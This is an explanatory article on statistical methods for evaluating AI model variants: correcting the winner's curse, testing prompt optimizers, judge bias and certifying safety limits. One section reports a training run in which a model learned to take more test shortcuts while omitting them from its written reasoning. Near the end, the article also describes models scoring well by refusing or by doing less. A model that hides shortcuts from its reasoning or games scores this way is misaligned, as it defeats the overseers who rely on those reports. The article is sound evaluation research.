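In November 2026, two groups published studies of language models that corrected for selection. Marchenko and Somov used White's Reality Check to test whether the best of several prompts really beats the starting prompt. Xu and colleagues estimated how many points luck adds to the top score on public leaderboards. A developer needs both answers, because a variant can be better than the baseline and still have an inflated score. Neither study covers refusals, jailbreaks or deception. The leaderboards mostly measure capabilities such as programming and customer service, and Marchenko and Somov's work on detecting toxic comments is the closest to a safety evaluation.

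### The best of 36 prompts

Marchenko and Somov ran several automated prompt optimizers on three benchmarks. Each run began with a single prompt, which served as the baseline. APE, EvoPrompt and GEPA ran on all three benchmarks, ProTeGi on two, and GPO and PRIME on one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the candidate prompts, and Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered the questions.

They also wrote eleven one-line edits of each starting prompt. The starting prompt for toxicity tells the model to prefer "not toxic" when unsure, and each edit replaces that rule with a stricter or looser one. The edits show how much a prompt's score can improve just by changing how readily the model flags a comment.

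The optimizers searched adaptively, but only on separate training and validation data, so the finished prompts count as a family fixed in advance.

They scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The groups were eight identities mentioned in the comments of CivilComments, ten genres of text in MultiNLI (where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another), and six languages in a multilingual toxicity benchmark. They calculated accuracy within each group by averaging the accuracy on the two possible labels, so a prompt couldn't gain by calling everything toxic.

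They then ran the Reality Check with 4,000 resamples and recorded the largest centered gain in each. The average of these 4,000 gains is the gain expected for the best prompt by luck alone, and their 95th percentile is the 5% cut-off.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Best gain (points) | Expected from luck | 5% cut-off | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.014 |
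| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

Only MultiNLI passed. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 useless prompts would gain on average. Leaving out the one-line edits hardly changed any of the p-values.

On CivilComments, accuracy on whichever label the model handled worse differed significantly from the baseline's for 31 of the 36 prompts, measured over the whole test set. It rose for 14 prompts and fell for 17, and the best gain was 5.5 points (p = 0.001). But most of the prompts had reduced one kind of error, missed toxic comments or false alarms, while increasing the other. When Marchenko and Somov averaged accuracy across the two labels, again over the whole test set, the best gain was 0.7 points, less than the 0.8 expected from luck alone. The same answers can therefore pass or fail depending on the metric, which is a good reason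 to choose the metric before seeing the results.

The p-value of 0.74 may be unreliable because White's theory covers smooth functions of averages, and the lowest of eight group scores isn't smooth when two groups are nearly tied. For a typical CivilComments prompt, the worst group stayed the same in only 47% of resamples. The whole-test comparison avoids this problem and gives a p-value of 0.53, so the conclusion probably still holds.

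Scoring by the worst group also makes improvements harder to detect, because each group contains only part of the test. On MultiNLI, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts beat the baseline significantly on the whole test set. When Marchenko and Somov split the same items into ten random groups and used the lowest group score, typically none of the prompts beat it significantly. A developer who reports the lowest score across a dozen hazard categories will have similar trouble detecting improvements.

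Before running the optimizers, Marchenko and Somov also predicted the cut-off for multilingual toxicity by extrapolating from the one-line edits, which gave 3.1 points. The best gain, 3.4 points, was above that prediction but below the 4.4-point cut-off they later calculated from the optimized prompts. The optimized prompts had noisier gains because their results differed from the baseline about twice as often as results from the edits did. Simple edits are therefore a poor basis for predicting the cut-off for optimized prompts.

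### A real gain for Amharic

The failure on multilingual toxicity hides an improvement. With the starting prompt, Gemma did worst on Amharic. One of GEPA's prompts raised its accuracy there by 6.1 points, but accuracy on German fell enough to make German the new worst group:

| Prompt | Amharic | German | Lowest score | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 72.1% | 77.7% | 72.1% | |
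| GEPA, first prompt | 78.2% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 2.4 points |
| GEPA, second prompt | 77.6% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 3.4 points |

The 6.1-point gain was significant after correction for all nine optimized prompts, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 10.1 points. The drop in German was not significant after correction for the six languages. The second prompt helped Amharic slightly less but had the better worst-group gain, so the best prompt also depends on which of the two measures is used.

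Picking the lowest-scoring language makes its baseline look slightly worse than it is, but Marchenko and Somov calculate that this explains less than a twentieth of the gain in Amharic. Before collecting the data, they had also predicted that Amharic would score lowest. GEPA's prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments with a false-alarm rate of 29%, while the best one-line edit caught 76% with a rate of 30%, so the gain did not come simply from flagging more comments.

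A developer who cares about one weak group can name it before the search and test the gain on that group. The p-value of 0.13 was correct, but it came from a different test, of whether any prompt raised the minimum over all six languages.

### Four gains that vanished on other models

Counting each benchmark's initially worst group separately, four prompts had significant gains, two on Amharic and two on the MultiNLI genre called *verbatim*. Marchenko and Somov ran all four unchanged on two other models:

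| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Amharic (first prompt) | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, Amharic (second prompt) | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, verbatim | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA, verbatim | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over to the other models, and three of the eight new results were significant losses: both of APE's, and GEPA's loss on verbatim with GPT-4o-mini. The other models weren't weaker in general, since with the starting prompt they were about as accurate as Gemma, and largely the same groups were hard for them.

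Luck in choosing the prompts can't explain all of this. If the prompts had done well on Gemma only by luck, their effects on another model should scatter around zero, without several significant losses. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the optimizers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes. Four prompts on two benchmarks are a small sample, but the check is cheap to repeat, since running the relevant prompts on a second model cost them less than $2.50 per benchmark.

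### Why ties defeat the ordinary bootstrap

Xu and colleagues set out to measure the winner's curse in the top score of a leaderboard.

A simple way to estimate how much selection inflates the best score is to bootstrap the items, record how much higher each resample's winner scores there than on the full set, and average these differences. This estimate is too low when several models are equally good, which is when luck matters most. Equally good models still get different scores on the real items, and the bootstrap treats those accidental gaps as real differences in quality, so the models that were lucky the first time win too many resamples. More items don't help, because the accidental gaps and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

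Drawing fewer items makes each resample noisier, so the accidental gaps matter less. The estimate then has to be scaled back to the full number of items. With N items, m items per resample and B resamples, the correction is

b̂ = √(m/N) × (1/B) Σ (winner's score in the resample − same model's score on all N items).

For 40 independent variants that are equally good, the estimate averages the true overstatement divided by √(1 + m/N). In the running example, luck adds 4.3 points to the best of 40 scores:

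| Items per resample | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 400 (ordinary bootstrap) | 3.1 points |
| 219 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 4.2 points |

The middle row uses Xu and colleagues' default resample size, m = N^0.9 rounded down. They avoid much smaller resamples because those also obscure real differences between models. In their simulation of two models with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 items, the better model almost always wins, so luck adds less than 0.01 points to the winning score. The correction still subtracts an average of 0.18 points with 268 items per resample and 0.82 points with 41.

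### Fourteen leaderboards

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point in seven of them. Six of the 14 show what makes it large or small:

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Top score | Correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 |
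| Tau2-Bench, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 |
| WildBench, everyday requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 |

Small benchmarks are the worst at separating models, but the number of items isn't the only factor. The retail and telecom tests have the same number of items and models, yet telecom has a clear leader, while five of the seven retail models are too close to separate.

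On SWE-bench Verified, two systems share first place with 79.2%, and correcting for selection lowers both to 78.3%. Because they are tied, both get the average of the corrections for first and second place, which is 0.90 points. The correction for first place alone would be 1.12 points. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The ranking is also uncertain. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of resamples and the third-placed system in 26%, and Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the leading group.

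To check the correction, the researchers split each benchmark's items in half 200 times, picked a winner on one half and scored it on the other. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The results varied a good deal between benchmarks. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed only 4.6 of those points. On the airline test, the correction removed 1.6 points too many.

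Marchenko and Somov found the same inflation when they compared each optimizer's chosen prompt with the other candidates it had tried. The best of those candidates scored 2.1 points higher on the test items than the chosen prompt. The advantage disappeared when they picked the best candidate on half of the items and measured it on the other half.

In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores are known, Xu and colleagues compared several corrections:

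| Correction | Average error of the winner's score | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Fewer items per resample | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes estimates how widely true scores vary and pulls every score toward the average accordingly. It did little here, probably because the 173 models differ so much in quality that most of the variation looks real, even though the leaders are nearly tied. Corrected scores are still imprecise, as the last column shows, because correction removes most of the systematic error but leaves the ordinary sampling noise.

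The method needs only a table of item scores between 0 and 1, so a developer could apply it to refusal rates as well as capability tests. The size of the correction might be quite different for refusal rates, since it depends on the number of items and on how similar the variants are. The method also assumes a fixed list of models, so it doesn't correct for an adaptive search.

### From a p-value to a lower limit

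The two studies' main results answer different questions. MultiNLI's p-value of 0.014 is evidence that some prompt beats the baseline, but it doesn't measure by how much. A corrected score of 78.3% doesn't establish that a system beats any particular rival. Inverting the max test can partly answer how much the best prompt improves on the baseline.

Let c be the test's 5% cut-off. The largest sampling error in the family, max(f_k − E(f_k)), exceeds c only 5% of the time. In the other 95%, every variant's error is at most c, and therefore

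E(f_k) ≥ f_k − c for every variant k.

Subtracting the cut-off from each observed gain thus gives a lower limit on each true gain, and all the limits hold together with 95% confidence. Marchenko and Somov's figures give these limits for the best prompts:

| Benchmark | Best gain | Cut-off | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 1.9 | 5.0 | −3.1 points |
| MultiNLI | 3.8 | 3.0 | +0.8 points |
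| Multilingual toxicity | 3.4 | 4.4 | −1.0 points |

A family passes the test when at least one of its lower limits is above zero. On MultiNLI, the best prompt gained 3.8 points, but the data support claiming a gain of only about 0.8 points.

Because the limits cover every variant, the developer can look at all the scores before deciding which variant to release. In the earlier case of 40 similar variants with a cut-off of 4.4 points, a winner with a gain of 6 points has a lower limit of 1.6, and a cheaper variant with a gain of 5 points has a lower limit of 0.6. Adding twenty noisy, broken checkpoints would raise the cut-off to 8.6 and push both limits below zero. If the developer divides gains by their standard errors, each variant's limit becomes f_k − c·s_k, and the winner's limit with the broken checkpoints included rises to 0.7.

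The 95% guarantee applies to all evaluations, including those that fail. If no variant is better than the baseline, the test still passes 5% of the time, and the winner's lower limit is wrong each of those times. A developer who publishes limits only after a pass therefore can't promise that 95% of them are right.

### Estimating the winner's true score

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) estimate the size of the effect. They take the rule for choosing a winner as given and estimate the true performance of whatever it chose. In an earlier version, they call this question complementary to White's.

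They compare three intervals. The *projection interval* is the two-sided version of the limits above. It extends above and below the winner's score by a cut-off for the largest error in either direction, so for equally noisy variants its width doesn't depend on how far the winner leads.

The *conditional interval* uses the runner-up's score. Suppose the scores are independent and normal with standard error σ. Among samples in which this variant wins and the runner-up scores r, the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below r cut off. If the winner scored x and its true value is μ, the probability of a score no higher than x is

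F(μ) = [Φ((x − μ)/σ) − Φ((r − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((r − μ)/σ)].

The value of μ that makes F equal to 50% is an estimate that is too high as often as it is too low. The values of μ that give F between 2.5% and 97.5% form a 95% interval. When scores are correlated, the cutoff also depends on the correlations.

The *hybrid interval* combines the two methods by first computing a very wide projection interval, with 99.5% confidence, and then applying the conditional method on the assumption that the true value lies inside it.

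For variant 17, with a score of 84.25%, a standard error of 2 points and 39 independent rivals, the answer depends heavily on the runner-up:

| Method | Runner-up at 83.75% | Runner-up at 80.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional estimate | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary 95% interval | 80.3% to 88.2% | 80.3% to 88.2% |
| Projection interval | 77.8% to 90.7% | 77.8% to 90.7% |
| Conditional interval | 55% to 87.4% | 79.5% to 88.2% |
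| Hybrid interval | 76.6% to 87.5% | 79.4% to 88.3% |

The conditional method barely changes the winner's score when it leads the runner-up by 4 points. If the lead is only half a point, the method lowers the estimate below the baseline's 80% and makes the interval extremely wide. This is because a variant whose true score is well below the runner-up's score would be expected to win only narrowly if it won at all, and the data give little indication of how far below the true score is.

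The conditional method's long intervals come with a 95% guarantee that holds separately for each variant that might win. The method can also account for a developer who reports a winner only after it passes the Reality Check. For the hybrid and projection intervals, the 95% guarantee holds only on average over all possible winners. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless there is a specific need for the stronger guarantee.

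They compare the methods on real data by selecting American neighborhoods where children from poor families later earned the most. Across 50 areas, the ordinary estimate of the benefit averaged 12.3 percentile points of adult income, the hybrid estimate 10.3 and the conditional estimate 8.2. The corrected intervals were wider, averaging 3.6 points for the hybrid method and 21.5 for the conditional, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary method. Empirical Bayes did badly here too. In simulations based on these data, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

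Other researchers have tried to shorten the intervals. *Valuing Winners* found the hybrid intervals too conservative in its own simulations. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the choice of winner, which smooths the sharp cutoff at the runner-up's score. It reports shorter intervals than existing methods give, with selections almost as good as taking the top scorers. It suggests leaderboards as one use.

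A correction can also show that luck does not explain a high score. Andrews and colleagues reexamine a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. The San Jose site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other 12 showed little effect. The government then tried the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where participants earned about $1,100 less than the control group. The winner's curse probably does not explain this failure, because San Jose's lead was so large that the conditional and hybrid estimates differ from the original by at most $3. The program very probably worked in San Jose but did not work elsewhere, much as the prompts that helped Gemma failed on the other two models.

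## What can a pass or a failure support about safety?

A developer whose best variant fails the test can't conclude that fine-tuning made no difference, because the evaluation may have had too few items to detect one. A pass is stronger evidence, but it concerns one checkpoint and one score, and most safety claims cover more than that.

### How many items does a 5-point gain need?

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects an improvement of a given size. Suppose a variant's true gain is g, and its results differ from the baseline's on a share D of the items. If the true gain were zero, the average gain on n items would have a standard error of √(D/n), and the cut-off lies z of these standard errors above zero. With a true gain of g, the standard error is slightly smaller, √((D − g²)/n). The developer detects the gain 80% of the time if g is 0.84 of these smaller standard errors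 above the cut-off. That requires

n = [(z√D + 0.84√(D − g²)) / g]²

items. For one variant chosen in advance, z is 1.64. For 40 variants with independent gains, it is about 3.02.

| True gain | Items with different results | Items needed, one variant | Items needed, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 120 | 290 |
| 5 points | 20% | 490 | 1,190 |
| 5 points | 10% | 250 | 590 |
| 2 points | 20% | 3,100 | 7,400 |

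Testing the best of many variants requires fewer evaluation items if the variants resemble one another. When the 40 gains have a correlation of 0.9, detecting a 5-point gain with 20% disagreement takes fewer than 800 items.

With 400 items and 20% disagreement, the developer would detect a 5-point gain 72% of the time when testing a single variant, but only 22% of the time when the variant is one of 40 independent ones. With 40 variants, a non-significant result is therefore the more likely outcome even if the variant is 5 points better.

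Published safety studies have similar limits. Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether software that blocks forbidden tool calls also discourages models from attempting them. They compared about 252 runs per model with blocking to as many without it. No model's rate of attempts changed significantly, and the largest difference was 4.5 percentage points. But they calculate that the study had 80% power only for differences of 10 to 13 points, and they conclude that a smaller deterrent effect remains possible. That range may be too low, because the 252 runs came from 84 set-ups repeated three times. If the repeats always agreed, the smallest detectable difference would be 17 to 22 points.

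A developer can make a failure more informative by reporting the largest improvement consistent with the data. In the earlier family of 40 similar variants, the cut-off was 4.4 points, and chance can lower a measured gain by about as much as it can raise one. A best variant with a measured gain of 4 points fails the test, but its true gain could be as high as 8.4 points. If the cut-off had been 1 point and every measured gain close to zero, the developer could say that no variant improved by much more than 1 point.

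### Searching for the most dangerous variant

Some developers search for the worst variant instead of the best. They might fine-tune a model in 40 ways to see whether any variant helps with dangerous requests. The max statistic is then the largest increase in harmful answers, and the null hypothesis is that no variant is more dangerous than the baseline.

Suppose the baseline gives harmful answers to 20 of 400 requests, or 5%. The worst variant gives 32, or 8%, with 18 newly harmful answers and 6 newly safe ones. A sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1.1% for that variant alone, which a Bonferroni correction for 40 variants raises to 45%. The developer hasn't shown that any variant is more dangerous than the baseline, but it would be a serious mistake to report that fine-tuning is harmless. The correction limits false alarms, but it also makes a real increase in harm harder to detect with each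 additional attack the developer tries.

To offer reassurance, the developer has to put an upper limit on the danger. One way is to calculate a 95% upper limit on each variant's true rate of harmful answers and report the largest. For 32 harmful answers in 400, the limit is almost 11%. The developer doesn't have to correct these limits for the number of variants, because the largest can be too low only if the limit for the variant with the highest true rate is too low, and that happens at most 5% of the time. Testing more variants can only raise the reported limit.

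The measured 8% may well overstate that variant's danger, for the same reason that the best safety score overstates safety. The developer can check this with little extra work by scoring the few worst variants again on new requests. However, the limit covers only the 40 variants that the developer tried, and an attacker with access to the model's weights can try others.

### A safer checkpoint or a safer recipe

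A pass on 400 items is evidence about the checkpoint the developer scored. In the seed experiment described earlier, the same recipe produced one model that gave harmful answers 73% of the time and another that did so 82% of the time. A test with several hundred items would probably find the first model significantly safer. That result would be correct for these two models, even though they came from the same recipe.

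Scores also vary between checkpoints of the same training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. They also trained 20 models of this size, ten with different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. Noise between late checkpoints correlated strongly with noise between runs, so a developer who has only one run can use its last checkpoints to guess which evaluations are unreliable. These results come from capability benchmarks and models trained from scratch, so refusal rates after fine-tuning may vary more or less.

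A small number of runs can leave it unclear whether a method meets a safety limit. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a simulated racing car with a limit of 25 time steps of barrier contact per episode, on average. Their main method averaged 30.5 over three runs, although two of the three met the limit. In a set of five runs, it averaged 22.5, and four met the limit. Random seeds may not explain the whole difference, because the five runs used a recalibrated component. The spread reported for the five runs is also too small for them to include the original three.

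Tetteh and Fleming compared recipes with a one-sided permutation test on whole runs, using three runs of each recipe. One recipe earned an average reward of 63.9 and another 21.6, each with a standard deviation of only 0.2, but the p-value was still 1/20, the lowest possible with so few runs. A developer who compares 40 recipes with a control recipe and applies Bonferroni needs at least six runs of each recipe, including the control, before any can pass, for a total of at least 246 training runs.

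A developer who releases the tested checkpoint may not need a claim about the recipe, but someone who publishes the recipe or plans to retrain with it does. Applying the recipe to a different base model requires further evidence, since the prompts tuned for Gemma lost their gains on other models.

### Gains created by the judge

An automated judge's mistakes can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose the baseline and a variant both respond harmfully to the same 80 of 400 prompts, but the variant's harmful responses now begin with a warning. The judge mistakes 20 of them for refusals and gets everything else right. The variant then passes 340 items and the baseline 320, for a gain of 5 points. All 20 disagreements favor the variant, so a sign-flip test gives a p-value of about one in a million.

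A permutation test cannot remove this error, because sign flips only rearrange the judge's marks, and those marks do differ between the two models. Adding items would only make the false gain more statistically significant.

Checking the judge against human raters might not raise suspicion either. In this example, the judge agrees with the raters on 97.5% of the 800 responses. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.92, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 "almost perfect".

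Arawjo simulated biased judges and found that ordinary tests could produce too many false positives even when agreement was high. For pass/fail marks, false positives became rarer as κ rose, but in one setting with κ = 0.81 the false-positive rate was still about 37% instead of 5%. For ratings on a scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99.

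Arawjo's remedy is *prediction-powered inference*, which estimates the judge's bias from a small set of human labels. In its simplest form,

corrected gain = judge's average gain on all items + average of (human gain − judge's gain) on the labeled items.

In the example, the average gain in the judge's scores is 5 points. On the labeled items, the gain measured with human labels averages about 5 points less than the judge's, so the corrected gain is close to zero. Arawjo's toolkit uses a refined version of this correction that gives the judge's scores less weight when they match the human labels poorly.

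The correction can also reveal an improvement that the judge missed. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses simulated data, the judge prefers long answers, and a new prompt makes the answers shorter but better. The judge's scores show a difference of −0.08 points on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 human-labeled items, the new prompt is ahead by 1.43 points, close to the true difference of 1.5.

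The method has a few requirements:

- The developer picks the items for human labeling at random.
- People label the same items for the baseline and for every variant.
- The developer tunes the judge on other items, since even small prompt changes made after seeing the labels would hide its errors.
- Arawjo recommends at least 30 labeled items and sets 15 as the minimum.

Thirty labeled items are enough for the method to work, but may be too few to settle the question. In the example, the judge makes a mistake on one item in 20, so 30 labeled items contain 1.5 mistakes on average, and the correction has a standard error of about 4 points. With 200 labeled items, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

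Arawjo gives a formula for how many human-labeled items the combined data are worth:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)),

where N is the number of items the judge scored, N_lab is the number that people also labeled, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the human results. With 400 items, 100 of them labeled, and ρ² = 0.6, the data are worth about 180 human-labeled items. That is far below the 490 needed to detect a 5-point gain reliably. The judge adds little if ρ² is below 0.2, and Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4.

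Labeling 30 responses each from the baseline and 40 variants takes 1,230 human judgments. Labeling 30 each from the baseline and a frozen shortlist of three variants takes only 120, so it makes sense to apply the correction to the shortlist.

### Scoring well by doing less

If the baseline fails 80 of 400 prompts, a model that refuses every request gains 20 percentage points and easily passes the family test, even though it is useless.

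Cartagena and Teixeira found a milder form of this problem. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, DeepSeek V3.2's share of runs without a forbidden tool call rose from 21% to 50%, with a p-value below 10⁻³². This was mainly because the model used its tools less. Runs with no tool calls rose from 7% to 35%, while among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%. The overall p-value doesn't show how much of the improvement came from good judgment and how much from inactivity. Leaving out the runs without calls doesn't fully separate the two, since making no call is the right response to a forbidden request.

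An even clearer example comes from the racing simulation, where one existing method kept its average barrier contact at 22.8 time steps, within the limit of 25, but earned an average reward of 0.2. Tetteh and Fleming's own method earned 31.8.

To guard against this, the developer can add harmless requests on which a refusal counts as a failure. The developer then claims that the variant is safer on harmful requests and at most, say, 2 points worse on harmless ones. For a single frozen variant, the developer can test each part of the claim at the full 5% level, because the claim is made only if both tests pass. The second test often needs more data. If the variant is truly as helpful as the baseline and differs from it on 10% of harmless requests, ruling out a 2-point loss with 80% power takes about 1,550 harmless requests.

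### Fewer mentions of shortcuts, more shortcuts

Training can also change what a model reveals without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

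Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. These results come from a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

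A developer who scored checkpoints by how often shortcut-related terms appeared in their reasoning would have seen a large improvement, and with enough items that improvement would have passed a family test. New test items wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the model's reasoning could omit its shortcuts on those too, so the developer would have had to examine the solutions.

### Meeting a fixed limit

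A real improvement may still leave a model too dangerous to release. A variant that reduces failures from 20% to 15% beats the baseline, but it doesn't meet a limit of 5%. To show that a variant meets that limit, the developer needs to reject a different null hypothesis, that the variant's true failure rate is above 5%.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, describe a method called *learn-then-test* that does this for many candidates at once. They apply it mainly to settings such as confidence thresholds and prompts, but it works for any fixed list of variants:

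1. Choose the limit α and the acceptable error rate δ, and score every variant on items that played no part in making it.
2. For each variant, count the failures. The p-value is the probability of that many failures or fewer if the true failure rate were exactly α.
3. Apply a correction that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ, such as Bonferroni or Holm.
4. Certify every variant that passes.

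With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified variants meet the limit, so the developer can choose any of them, such as the most helpful one, without further correction.

The number of variants affects how many failures each one may have. These are the Bonferroni thresholds for 400 items, a limit of 5% and an error rate of 5%:

| Variants tested | Most failures allowed | Measured failure rate |
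|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 7 | 1.75% |

A measured failure rate just under 5% is never enough to show that the true rate is below 5%, because luck could easily have lowered the measured rate. Farzaneh and Simeone demonstrate this problem with a simple classifier, using a 20% limit on its error and accepting a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. Over repeated splits of the data, picking the setting with the lowest measured error exceeded the limit more than 10% of the time, while their method stayed within the accepted 10%.

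*Fixed-sequence testing* can avoid the stricter thresholds. The developer ranks the variants by their scores on the search items, then tests them in that order on new items, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first variant that fails. Each variant can then have up to 12 failures and still pass. The developer certifies an unsafe variant only if the first unsafe one in the ranking passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. But one unlucky result near the top prevents the developer from certifying any variant below it.

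With this null hypothesis, no variant can be certified if the evaluation is too small, whereas a comparison with the baseline can then produce a falsely reassuring "no significant difference". Strict limits therefore need large evaluations. A single variant with no failures on 400 items has a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.75% on its failure rate. To meet a limit of 0.1%, the threshold for AILuminate's top grade, it would need no failures on 2,995 items, or on about 6,700 with a Bonferroni correction for 40 variants.

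The certificate covers the average failure rate on prompts like those in the test. A variant could meet a 5% limit while failing every prompt in a small category, and attackers will look for that category. A developer worried about particular hazards can set a separate limit for each.

### What to report

Readers can judge a best score only if they know how the developer found it. A report should include:

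- **Variants:** how many the developer scored, including the discarded ones, and preferably the results for every item.
- **Search:** whether a fixed plan produced the variants or earlier scores influenced later ones, which items guided the search, and how many training runs each recipe had.
- **Baseline:** the exact model and prompt, with its score on the same items.
- **Scoring:** the judge's version and prompt, how the developer chose items for human labeling, and the result after correction. For refusal tests, the report should also give the results on harmless requests.
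- **Test:** the null hypothesis, the statistic, the number of resamples or sign flips, and which related items stayed together.
- **Result:** the p-value for the whole family, the measured gain, the gain corrected for selection, and its lower limit. After a failure, the upper limit is more useful.

Take the earlier family of 40 similar variants, in which the winner gained 6 points and the cut-off was 4.4. If the variants were equally good, luck would lift the best gain by about 1.4 points on average. The developer's statement might read:

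"We trained once at each of five learning rates, saved eight checkpoints per run as planned, and scored all 40 on the same 400 prompts. The best checkpoint gained 6 points over the original model (White's Reality Check, 4,000 resamples, p = 0.008). Correcting for selection reduces the gain to about 4.6 points, with a 95% lower limit of 1.6. We have not tested whether training again at the same learning rate would also produce a safer model."
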